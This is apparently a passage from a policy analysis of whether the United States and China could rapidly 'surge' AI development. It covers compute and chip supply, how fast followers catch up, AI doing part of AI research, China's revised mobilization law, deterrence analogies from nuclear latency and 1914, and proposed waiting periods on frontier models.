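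DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, reached a similar position with far fewer resources. It reports that it trained V3 over about two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a weaker version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. The company acknowledges that these figures exclude earlier research and experiments. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates V3 to December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 to January 2025, four months after OpenAI first released a reasoning model.

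Moonshot, another Chinese company, took longer to get close and then stayed there. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and Kimi K3 a year later. On December 3, 2026, its Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best models that companies keep to themselves, as calculated by Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

Meta had the most hardware but remains the furthest behind. It was already an established AI developer when its Llama 4 models disappointed in the spring of 2025. It then spent about $14 billion on a stake in the data company Scale AI, put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new group and recruited researchers from its competitors. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Wonder a score of 44, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The score doesn't cover the larger Muse Wonder Full, so Meta may be somewhat closer than this suggests.

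Four cases are too few to settle anything, and the companies differed in much more than chips. But hardware clearly doesn't explain which of them got close to the frontier. Even the quickest needed well over a year, which is discouraging for any government thinking of setting up a new national laboratory after a warning. These times matter less for a surge that relies on companies already at the frontier.

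### Borrowed methods

All four late entrants learned from others. Google and OpenAI published many of the basic methods before 2023, and recruits brought unpublished know-how. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 describes a design similar to that of DeepSeek's V3, which DeepSeek had published in detail seven months earlier.

Developers can also train their own model on the answers of a competitor's model, a technique called distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee's report attributed much of China's apparent progress to distillation. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimates because compute from outside the final training run may have contributed to what such a model can do. Distillation can therefore make a follower look more efficient than it is.

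A secret race would remove much of this help. If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing and kept their best models inside government networks, an American company that had fallen behind couldn't read their papers or query their models. It could still use open models that had already been released, and it would know that a given capability was possible, which can prevent a lot of wasted research. Spies might obtain some of the missing information.

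Anthropic treats its methods as immediately useful to competitors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

Models whose weights anyone can download show how quickly followers catch up under today's open conditions. Besides Kimi K3.1 Pro, Raschka measured Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, and put it 177 days behind. Amazon has plenty of chips, so its longer delay is another sign that hardware isn't decisive. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found an average gap of about four months, using two measures. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity, which matters more to a defense ministry,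 at six to seven months.

Such figures depend on which tests are used. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every test belongs to a particular period, so a single fixed set of tests misjudges the gap over time. The figures also compare released models, while companies use better ones internally. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's index, 6.9 points above its best public model, whereas its public models had gained only 4.7 points between June and August.

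### AI as research labor

All these estimates assume that a government can't quickly increase the number of skilled people. That may be changing, because AI systems now do some of the researchers' work. If a copy of a model can do a researcher's work, adding chips can increase research labor as well as the number of experiments.

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its systems in May 2026. In a test of speeding up training code, the company's model achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025 and a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another experiment, Claude agents studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the performance gap in about a week. The agents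 closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour.

Under the formula for research progress, a surge could speed up progress much more if AI did all the research work. A government could then divide its chips between running AI researchers and running their experiments. The best split would be 55 percent for the researchers and 45 percent for the experiments. Doubling the chips would double both inputs and therefore the pace of progress. With a fixed human staff, doubling the chips raises the pace by only about 37 percent.

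AI isn't close to doing all the work yet. The supervision result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models, and people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Anthropic says that choosing which problems matter is still mostly a human strength, and it expects human review of AI-written code to become a bottleneck. METR found that AI couldn't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that it might soon.

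METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of it. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

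Others doubt that AI labor explains so much of the acceleration. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic was simply late to the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning. When Anthropic polled 130 employees, their median estimate was that AI made their work go four times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a speedup that large very unlikely.

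If Tadepalli is right, extra chips would still help a great deal in a surge, because experiments were driving much of the progress. If nostalgebraist is right, the leading companies have already made most of the gain, and a surge could not repeat it. Public readers can't settle the matter from METR's own evidence because Anthropic redacted so much of it.

### A leader that pulls away

AI research labor also helps the country that already has it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's laboratories begin to progress at twice the normal pace while the other country's continue at the normal pace. If the follower takes six months to notice, decide and gather resources, as in the timing test's starting example, the rival will by then be six months of normal progress ahead. Raising the follower's pace to 1.8 times normal, the gain from pooled compute alone, would never close the gap because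 the rival would still be moving faster. Tripling the follower's pace would close it in another six months.

Open-weight models show a milder form of the same problem. If the leaders have doubled their pace, a follower that stays 93 days behind is now about twice as far behind in capability.

The rival's acceleration could also be hard to see. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' scale usually detected a sudden doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of the simulations in which the pace had not changed. The change may take longer to detect from published models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that anyone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that its pace had not changed, apart from one jump. Data on its internal models revealed the acceleration.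 A foreign government would need spies to get equivalent data on a Chinese laboratory.

At the end of 2026 this danger is smaller for the United States than the example suggests, because the companies with the clearest signs of acceleration are American. They have done this without a government program, which weakens the case for starting one now. An American surge would also probably begin with American companies ahead. The hedge would be much riskier for a country whose companies were behind when the warning came.

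Governments can learn more about their own companies than about a rival's. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their compute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already passed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Officials who tracked AI's share of research and the division of compute would better understand what a surge could achieve than officials who only counted chips.

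### Unused methods as a reserve

If algorithms matter as much as Kaplan says, a hedge could also include a stock of methods. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies agree to limits on pretraining loss and not pass them until they can better understand and monitor their models. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the idea but warns that researchers would keep finding better methods they weren't allowed to use, so a company that broke the limit could catch up very quickly. The same would happen if companies moved compute to safety research and later moved it back.

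Larsen and colleagues regard unused algorithmic progress as a risk, but a surge planner wants it. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of it would be worth as much as a sixfold increase in compute. It needs no buildings or cooling, and unlike stored chips, it doesn't tie up scarce hardware.

Holding unused methods in reserve has drawbacks, though. Methods are far easier to steal than data centers. Engineers also have to test them at full scale before they can trust them, so there would still be some delay in using them. No company would leave its best ideas unused while its competitors went ahead, so the reserve could exist only under an agreement that restrained them all. Without one, a government can still prepare by deciding how companies would share methods in an emergency. The legal route would be a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, if the companies were willing.

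### Copies, catching up and the frontier

For deployment, more resources do produce more useful AI quickly. The main delay is getting approved models onto suitable machines, and officials can do that in advance. After that, the limit is people. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software within weeks, so many that fixing them became slower than finding them. Paying engineers to repair hospital and power-grid software might therefore add more to a deployment surge than buying another 10,000 chips.

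A company already near the frontier could plausibly match a rival's model within the 6 months that the timing test allows. Open-weight models suggest that catching up takes three to seven months. The compute needed to reach a given capability also falls over time, so a follower that starts six months late may need only about 40 percent as much. This estimate assumes that the follower can see what the rival has done, and catching up in a secret race could take much longer. A new organization would probably need 15 months or more.

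A surge built mostly on chips looks like a weak way to advance the frontier. Pooling American compute might bring a one-time gain of a few months, but it would hurt customers considerably and create pressure to shorten safety tests. The result would depend mostly on skilled teams and their methods, so keeping the leading company's team intact and supplying it with chips would probably work better than merging several companies. This judgment will need revising if AI systems come to do most research themselves, because chips would then speed up progress much more. The country that reached that point first would have the stronger surge, and its rival would have the least time to respond.

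## China's capacity to surge and the effects on rivalry

China could surge too. Its government has wider legal powers over companies than the US government has and can supply electricity to new sites more easily, but the country is short of advanced chips. American preparations might convince Chinese leaders that racing would gain them little, or might alarm them into racing.

### A mobilization law that now covers data

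China's National Defense Mobilization Law took effect in 2010. The legislature's standing committee revised it on August 28, 2026, and the new version has applied since October 1. The provisions below come from the text printed in the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily (人民日报, *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行*, 2026).

The standing committee decides whether to mobilize all or part of the country, and the president issues the order. If a threat requires an immediate response, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, can use mobilization powers before the committee decides, reporting to it as they do so. The revision also allows the government to mobilize against threats to China's "development interests", in addition to threats to sovereignty, territory and security. Leaders who thought that an American lead in AI endangered the economy could probably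 use the law without claiming any military danger.

| Question | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Can the government make suppliers serve it first? | Yes, once it mobilizes, including suppliers of data and software | Yes, with rated orders |
| Can it take over civilian facilities? | Yes, with compensation | Not under the Defense Production Act |
| Must companies prepare in peacetime? | Those with wartime tasks must stock equipment, data and software, and hold drills | Only if a contract requires it |
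| Must companies report their capacity? | Yes, in regular surveys | Yes, if officials demand it |
| Do the powers expire? | No | On December 11, unless Congress renews them |

Chinese military writers have begun to discuss computing power as something to mobilize. In November Zhang Cong (2026), a scholar at China's National Defense University, wrote in the armed forces' newspaper, the PLA Daily, that data, computing power and unmanned systems were becoming mobilization resources. Zhang also described AI as an important part of the "development interests" in the revised law. A month earlier Li Weihai, who heads a school of national security at a Beijing law university, told China Defense News that the revision extends mobilization to data, the scheduling of computing power and network protection.

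This is Li's interpretation. The law's provisions on stockpiles and military production mention data and software but not computing power, and Zhang acknowledges that ministries still have to write detailed rules. An earlier article in the same newspaper, by Li Jinliang (2026), proposed converting from peace to war in three stages, each with its own triggers and chain of command, and creating a live database of the country's production capacity. American proposals for triggers and chip counts are very similar. None of the three articles describes a plan to direct AI companies' chips toward one model.

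The law is also largely untested. Beijing has not ordered a national mobilization since 2010, and in September China Defense News conceded that recent local exercises had exposed weak points. Still, the government already owns much of the power grid and has party committees inside China's technology companies, so officials may be able to redirect a good deal of computing by asking, without a formal order.

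### Plenty of electricity, too few chips

Electricity supply would not delay a Chinese surge. By official figures, China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the American national project that Berg and Ho imagined would draw 7.4 gigawatts. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Tian and Wen, 2026) suggests that this build-out could help China narrow the gap in AI.

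The state also plans where data centers go. Since 2022 a program called "Eastern Data, Western Computing" has steered them toward eight hubs, several in western regions with cheap land and power. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, puts the program's target for national computing capacity in 2025 at 300 exaflops, or 300 quintillion calculations a second. The target covers computing of every kind, so it is a poor guide to how large a model China could train. In 2023 the country had 14 national supercomputing centers, 633 large data centers and 60 centers for AI.

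For a while, China built data centers faster than demand for them grew. In July 2025 Reuters reported that many of the newer centers were running at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity and that officials wanted a national network to sell the surplus. Idle machines would be very useful in a surge, but these were spread over many sites and often had older chips. There is less spare capacity now, at least in the best hardware. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei, the country's main designer of AI chips, put off selling them abroad because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make.

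Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the computing capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to count the buildings' cooling units, which indicate how much power the computers inside can use, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips would have been available to fill the buildings. They arrived at about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type, which together equal 81,000 H100s, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000.

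Horinger is probably one of the three largest AI sites in China. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. It gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt its computers draw, less than half of the 1,000 or more that a 100-megawatt site full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips would get.

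A mobilization order couldn't increase China's chip supply much within a year. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly 4 percent of Nvidia's. The tightest constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which American export controls keep from Chinese buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of memory that year, it would produce only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

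Imports could add more to China's computing power than mobilization could. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. According to the trade site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, foreign clouds give them access to the equivalent of about a million H100s this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. All the 910C chips that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026 equal about 690,000 H100s. Other governments could order their companies to cut off this rented capacity once a Chinese surge became obvious, so Beijing would have reason to use it before anyone noticed the surge. Washington might not notice for some time. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China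 Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its compute without something like identity checks on cloud customers.

### What a Chinese surge could do

China is badly placed to run a large deployment surge, since every extra copy of a model needs chips. It is better placed for a capability surge than the chip figures suggest, because it has enough hardware for one frontier-sized training run. Under the assumptions used earlier for a 90-day run, Horinger alone could perform about 2.2 × 10^26 operations. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than half of that. A real run at Horinger would probably perform fewer operations, because the software for Chinese chips is still buggy and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

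Pooling would ease China's shortage of compute for the experiments that lead up to a training run. The Chinese government could order its leading laboratories to share chips and unpublished methods, whereas the US government could arrange this only through a voluntary agreement. If the largest Chinese developer controls only a tenth of the country's usable AI chips (an invented figure), pooling would multiply its compute tenfold. By the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted, that increase equals about eight months of ordinary progress. The leading American developer would gain less than five months from pooling.

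American officials should therefore expect a Chinese surge to be concentrated, aimed at a better model and nearly invisible to satellites.

### The case that readiness deters

Some countries can build nuclear weapons quickly but have chosen not to. Political scientists call this ability nuclear latency, and Japan is the usual example because it has a large stock of plutonium and an advanced nuclear industry. Jonathan Schell's 1984 book *The Abolition* based a disarmament plan on this idea. The nuclear powers would dismantle their weapons but keep the means to rebuild them. No country would gain much by cheating, because the others would soon rearm.

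A surge hedge works similarly if each side believes the other could quickly follow with its own surge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country needs 2 months to notice a rival's surge and decide to respond. It then needs 10 months to gather and convert its resources, or 7 if it signed contracts in advance.

| Who has prepared | If the US moves first | If China moves first |
|---|---|---|
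| Neither | US finishes 2 months ahead | China finishes 2 months ahead |
| Only the US | US finishes 5 months ahead | US finishes 1 month ahead |
| Both | US finishes 2 months ahead | China finishes 2 months ahead |
| Both, with 1 month to notice and decide | US finishes 1 month ahead | China finishes 1 month ahead |

When both countries have prepared equally well, the one that starts a surge first gains only the time the other takes to notice and decide to respond. Detecting a surge quickly then does more to discourage a race than having more chips. Neither government has much reason to start if it knows it can't get more than a month or two ahead, unless it believes that such a short lead in AI would be decisive.

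The nuclear record partly supports this argument. Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Influence without Arms* (2024) that nuclear latency can strengthen deterrence and bring influence but can also set off conflict and arms races, depending largely on whether a country shows restraint. Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) identifies a related trade-off in bargaining. A country with little nuclear technology can't credibly threaten to build a bomb, and one on the verge of a bomb can't credibly promise to stop, so countries in between have the most leverage.

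Iran had gone beyond that point by June 2025. It had enriched uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, and Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites because it was almost able to build a nuclear weapon.

The analogy to nuclear hedging is weaker for AI. A country with a bomb can deter others by threatening retaliation, but a country with surge capacity can threaten only to catch up. Outsiders can also detect a nuclear test, but no comparable event would show them that a country has gone from preparing to racing in AI. And companies in a country with a surge hedge keep building frontier models, so the country isn't abstaining as a nuclear hedger does.

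### The case that readiness provokes

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, objected to plans like Schell's. In his 2009 essay *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?*, he pictured a dozen countries with plans to rebuild their arsenals at short notice and to destroy one another's facilities first. Any crisis could then start a race to rearm, and whoever finished first could coerce the rest.

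The second row of the table shows how something similar could happen in AI. If only the United States prepares, China finishes behind even when it starts first, unless it keeps its surge secret for more than three months. American readiness would therefore encourage China to start early and in secret, when it was meant to discourage that. In the third row, both sides can finish in 7 months instead of 10, which leaves diplomats less time to stop a surge that began by mistake.

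*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models a rivalry in which a threat from one country leads the other to pour labor, electricity and data centers into AI, and the first may then try to damage those inputs. The paper cites Iranian drone attacks on data centers as an example. The model is a causal diagram that Clancy and Naugle have not yet turned into a simulation, so it can't be used to estimate how likely these events are. But it suggests that a powered site waiting for chips, or a warehouse of spare transformers, would be an obvious target for sabotage.

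Stored resources could also make progress more abrupt. In the earlier examples, a pacing reserve was 2.4 times the compute in use, and a year of unused methods was worth about 0.3 units of capability. Together they would add about 0.45 units, or nearly ten months of ordinary progress. Engineers would release all of it during an emergency, and the new model might be much more capable than any that evaluators had studied.

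### What 1914 can and can't show

People who fear this kind of spiral usually point to the start of the First World War. Russia began secret preparations on July 26, 1914, after Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia. On July 29 the tsar approved general mobilization, withdrew his approval that evening, and approved it again the next day. Germany demanded that Russia stop, then declared war on August 1. Germany's war plan required an attack through Belgium almost as soon as its army mobilized, which left little time for anyone to reconsider.

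Historians disagree about how much the mobilizations of 1914 mattered. A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Time-Table* (1969) that railway schedules pushed statesmen into a war none of them had planned. Fritz Fischer had argued in 1961 that German leaders knowingly accepted the risk of a wider war because they wanted to dominate Europe. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) divides responsibility among several governments.

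Marc Trachtenberg's 1991 article *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* challenged the idea of a runaway process. He argued that the leaders ordered general mobilization knowing it would mean war. If so, July 1914 is more a warning about leaders who accept a war than about mobilization that escapes their control.

The disagreement affects how much a surge planner should fear an accidental race. If Taylor was right, the preparations themselves are dangerous. If Fischer or Trachtenberg was right, the rival's intentions matter more, and holding back to avoid alarming a determined rival would leave a country unprepared without changing the rival's plans.

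Two details of Russia's mobilization are useful whichever side is right. Ministers wanted to mobilize only against Austria-Hungary, as a limited signal, but their generals objected that an improvised partial mobilization would wreck the full one. A government that wants to surge in stages must therefore plan each stage in advance, or it may find in a crisis that its only options are a full surge or none. Russia also kept its early measures secret, but Germany noticed them and assumed the worst.

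An AI surge would give governments more time to talk than they had in 1914. Armies went straight into battle once mobilized, but a training run takes months to produce results after engineers redirect chips to it.

### Open preparations and hidden ones

A hedge can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it. But a rival that knew exactly which sites and companies a surge would use could attack them or plan around them. The sensible compromise is to disclose the program's existence and limits but keep site lists, some triggers and the details of drills secret.

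Some preparations are harder than others to tell apart from racing.

| Preparation | What China might see | Could it look like racing? |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared experts on call | Almost nothing | Hardly |
| Standby contracts for a share of commercial chips | Published rules, occasional drills | Only slightly, since the chips keep serving customers |
| Powered sites without chips | Buildings, substations and cooling | Yes, because nobody outside can see that the halls are empty |
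| A large store of chips | Big orders through known suppliers | Yes |
| Strong models or methods held back | Nothing, unless someone leaks | Yes, very much so |

The political scientist Robert Jervis analyzed this problem, known as the security dilemma, in 1978. Steps that make one country safer make others feel less safe, but Jervis argued that the dilemma eases when others can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. By that test, the most threatening surge plans would pool the country's compute to train a better model, and the least threatening would run many copies of a model to repair hospital and power-grid software, especially if the government publishes the fixes.

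In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Officials could also use the hotline to give notice of surge drills, though each government would still have to decide whether to believe the other.

### Racing now, hedging and agreed restraint

Suppose, with invented numbers, that American officials rate the harm from each outcome from 0 to 100 and think there is a 25 percent chance that China is racing or will soon start.

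| Policy | Harm if China isn't racing | Harm if China is racing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0 | 90 | 22.5 |
| Surge hedge | 5 | 65 | 20 |
| Race now | 40 | 50 | 42.5 |

The hedge comes out slightly ahead. Racing becomes the better choice only if the chance that China is racing exceeds 70 percent. But these averages assume that American policy has no effect on China. If the preparations alarm Beijing and raise the chance of a race from 25 to 30 percent, the hedge's average rises to 23, making it worse than doing nothing. If they deter Beijing and cut the chance to 15 percent, the average falls to 14. Small changes in Chinese behavior can therefore matter more than the hedge's direct cost, and nobody has good data on how China would respond.

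Cheap preparations would probably not provoke China much. China has rewritten its mobilization law, and American companies are already openly spending over $700 billion a year, so a reserve of experts with security clearances would add little to Beijing's worries. A national stockpile of chips would add more. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that some Americans want, a question that applies mainly to racing.

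Agreed restraint aims to lower the chance of a race directly. If a treaty with inspections cut that chance to 10 percent, the average cost in this example would be 9 with no preparation and 11 with the hedge, so a government that trusted the treaty could stop paying for the hedge. But the hedge may be part of why China keeps the treaty. Many arms control agreements similarly rely on the parties knowing that cheating would bring a quick response.

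Restraint also needs verification, and an agreement that limited only the largest sites would miss a 30-megawatt training run like the one described earlier.

### Waiting periods and who could suspend them

Several proposals would slow American AI development before any treaty exists. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among democracies, then talks with China. He thinks companies could slow down together without giving up the American lead, and that even one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risks.

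The November sequel proposes a "waiting period", at first of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and still lets the new model do safety and security work in that time. Amodei notes that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China.

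Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses a forecasting model to estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days on every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are the middle values of wide ranges. A 14-day wait would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. So if the estimate is right and China's pace doesn't change, the longer wait would shorten the American lead by about two months.

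A surge hedge could make that loss easier to accept, because a government that can accelerate quickly takes less risk by slowing down. Suspending the waiting period would also be one of the fastest surge measures available. The company would already have trained the new model, so officials could let the model start on research the same day, without moving any chips.

Being able to lift the wait quickly is convenient, but it is also the weak point. In any tense month, someone would argue for suspending the wait, and a company in a close commercial race would have its own reasons to agree. Congress would need to decide in advance who can suspend it, on what evidence and for how long. The staged triggers described earlier would fit, with a suspension allowed only at the last stage. China might give the United States little credit for a limit that the president could lift overnight.

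Outside evaluators would strengthen the hedge at least as much as waiting would. With access to the companies' internal models, they could tell the government how large a jump in capability a surge would bring and whether anyone was ready to test the result.

Critics object to pacing for opposite reasons. Lifland supports the waiting period but considers it too short. The AI Futures Project, for which Lifland writes, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a slowdown. It argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had earlier supported a pause on the condition that well-resourced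 laboratories in several countries stop on the same terms.

Others doubt that companies will slow down, or object to who is asking. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, and gave Elon Musk rather than China as the reason. Karpf (2026), *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Terry (2026), *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception outside Anthropic as "chilly". A slowdown that kept companies in their current positions would benefit the leading company, but that motive doesn't settle whether the policy is good.

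The AI Futures Project's plan depends on surge capacity more than Amodei's does. If talks failed and China kept racing, the United States would have to resume development quickly enough not to lose. After a pause of a year or more, some researchers would have left, companies might have ordered fewer chips, and China might have closed most of the gap. The government would need to pay to keep teams together and machines up to date during the pause, and to persuade China that this was only a precaution in case the talks failed.
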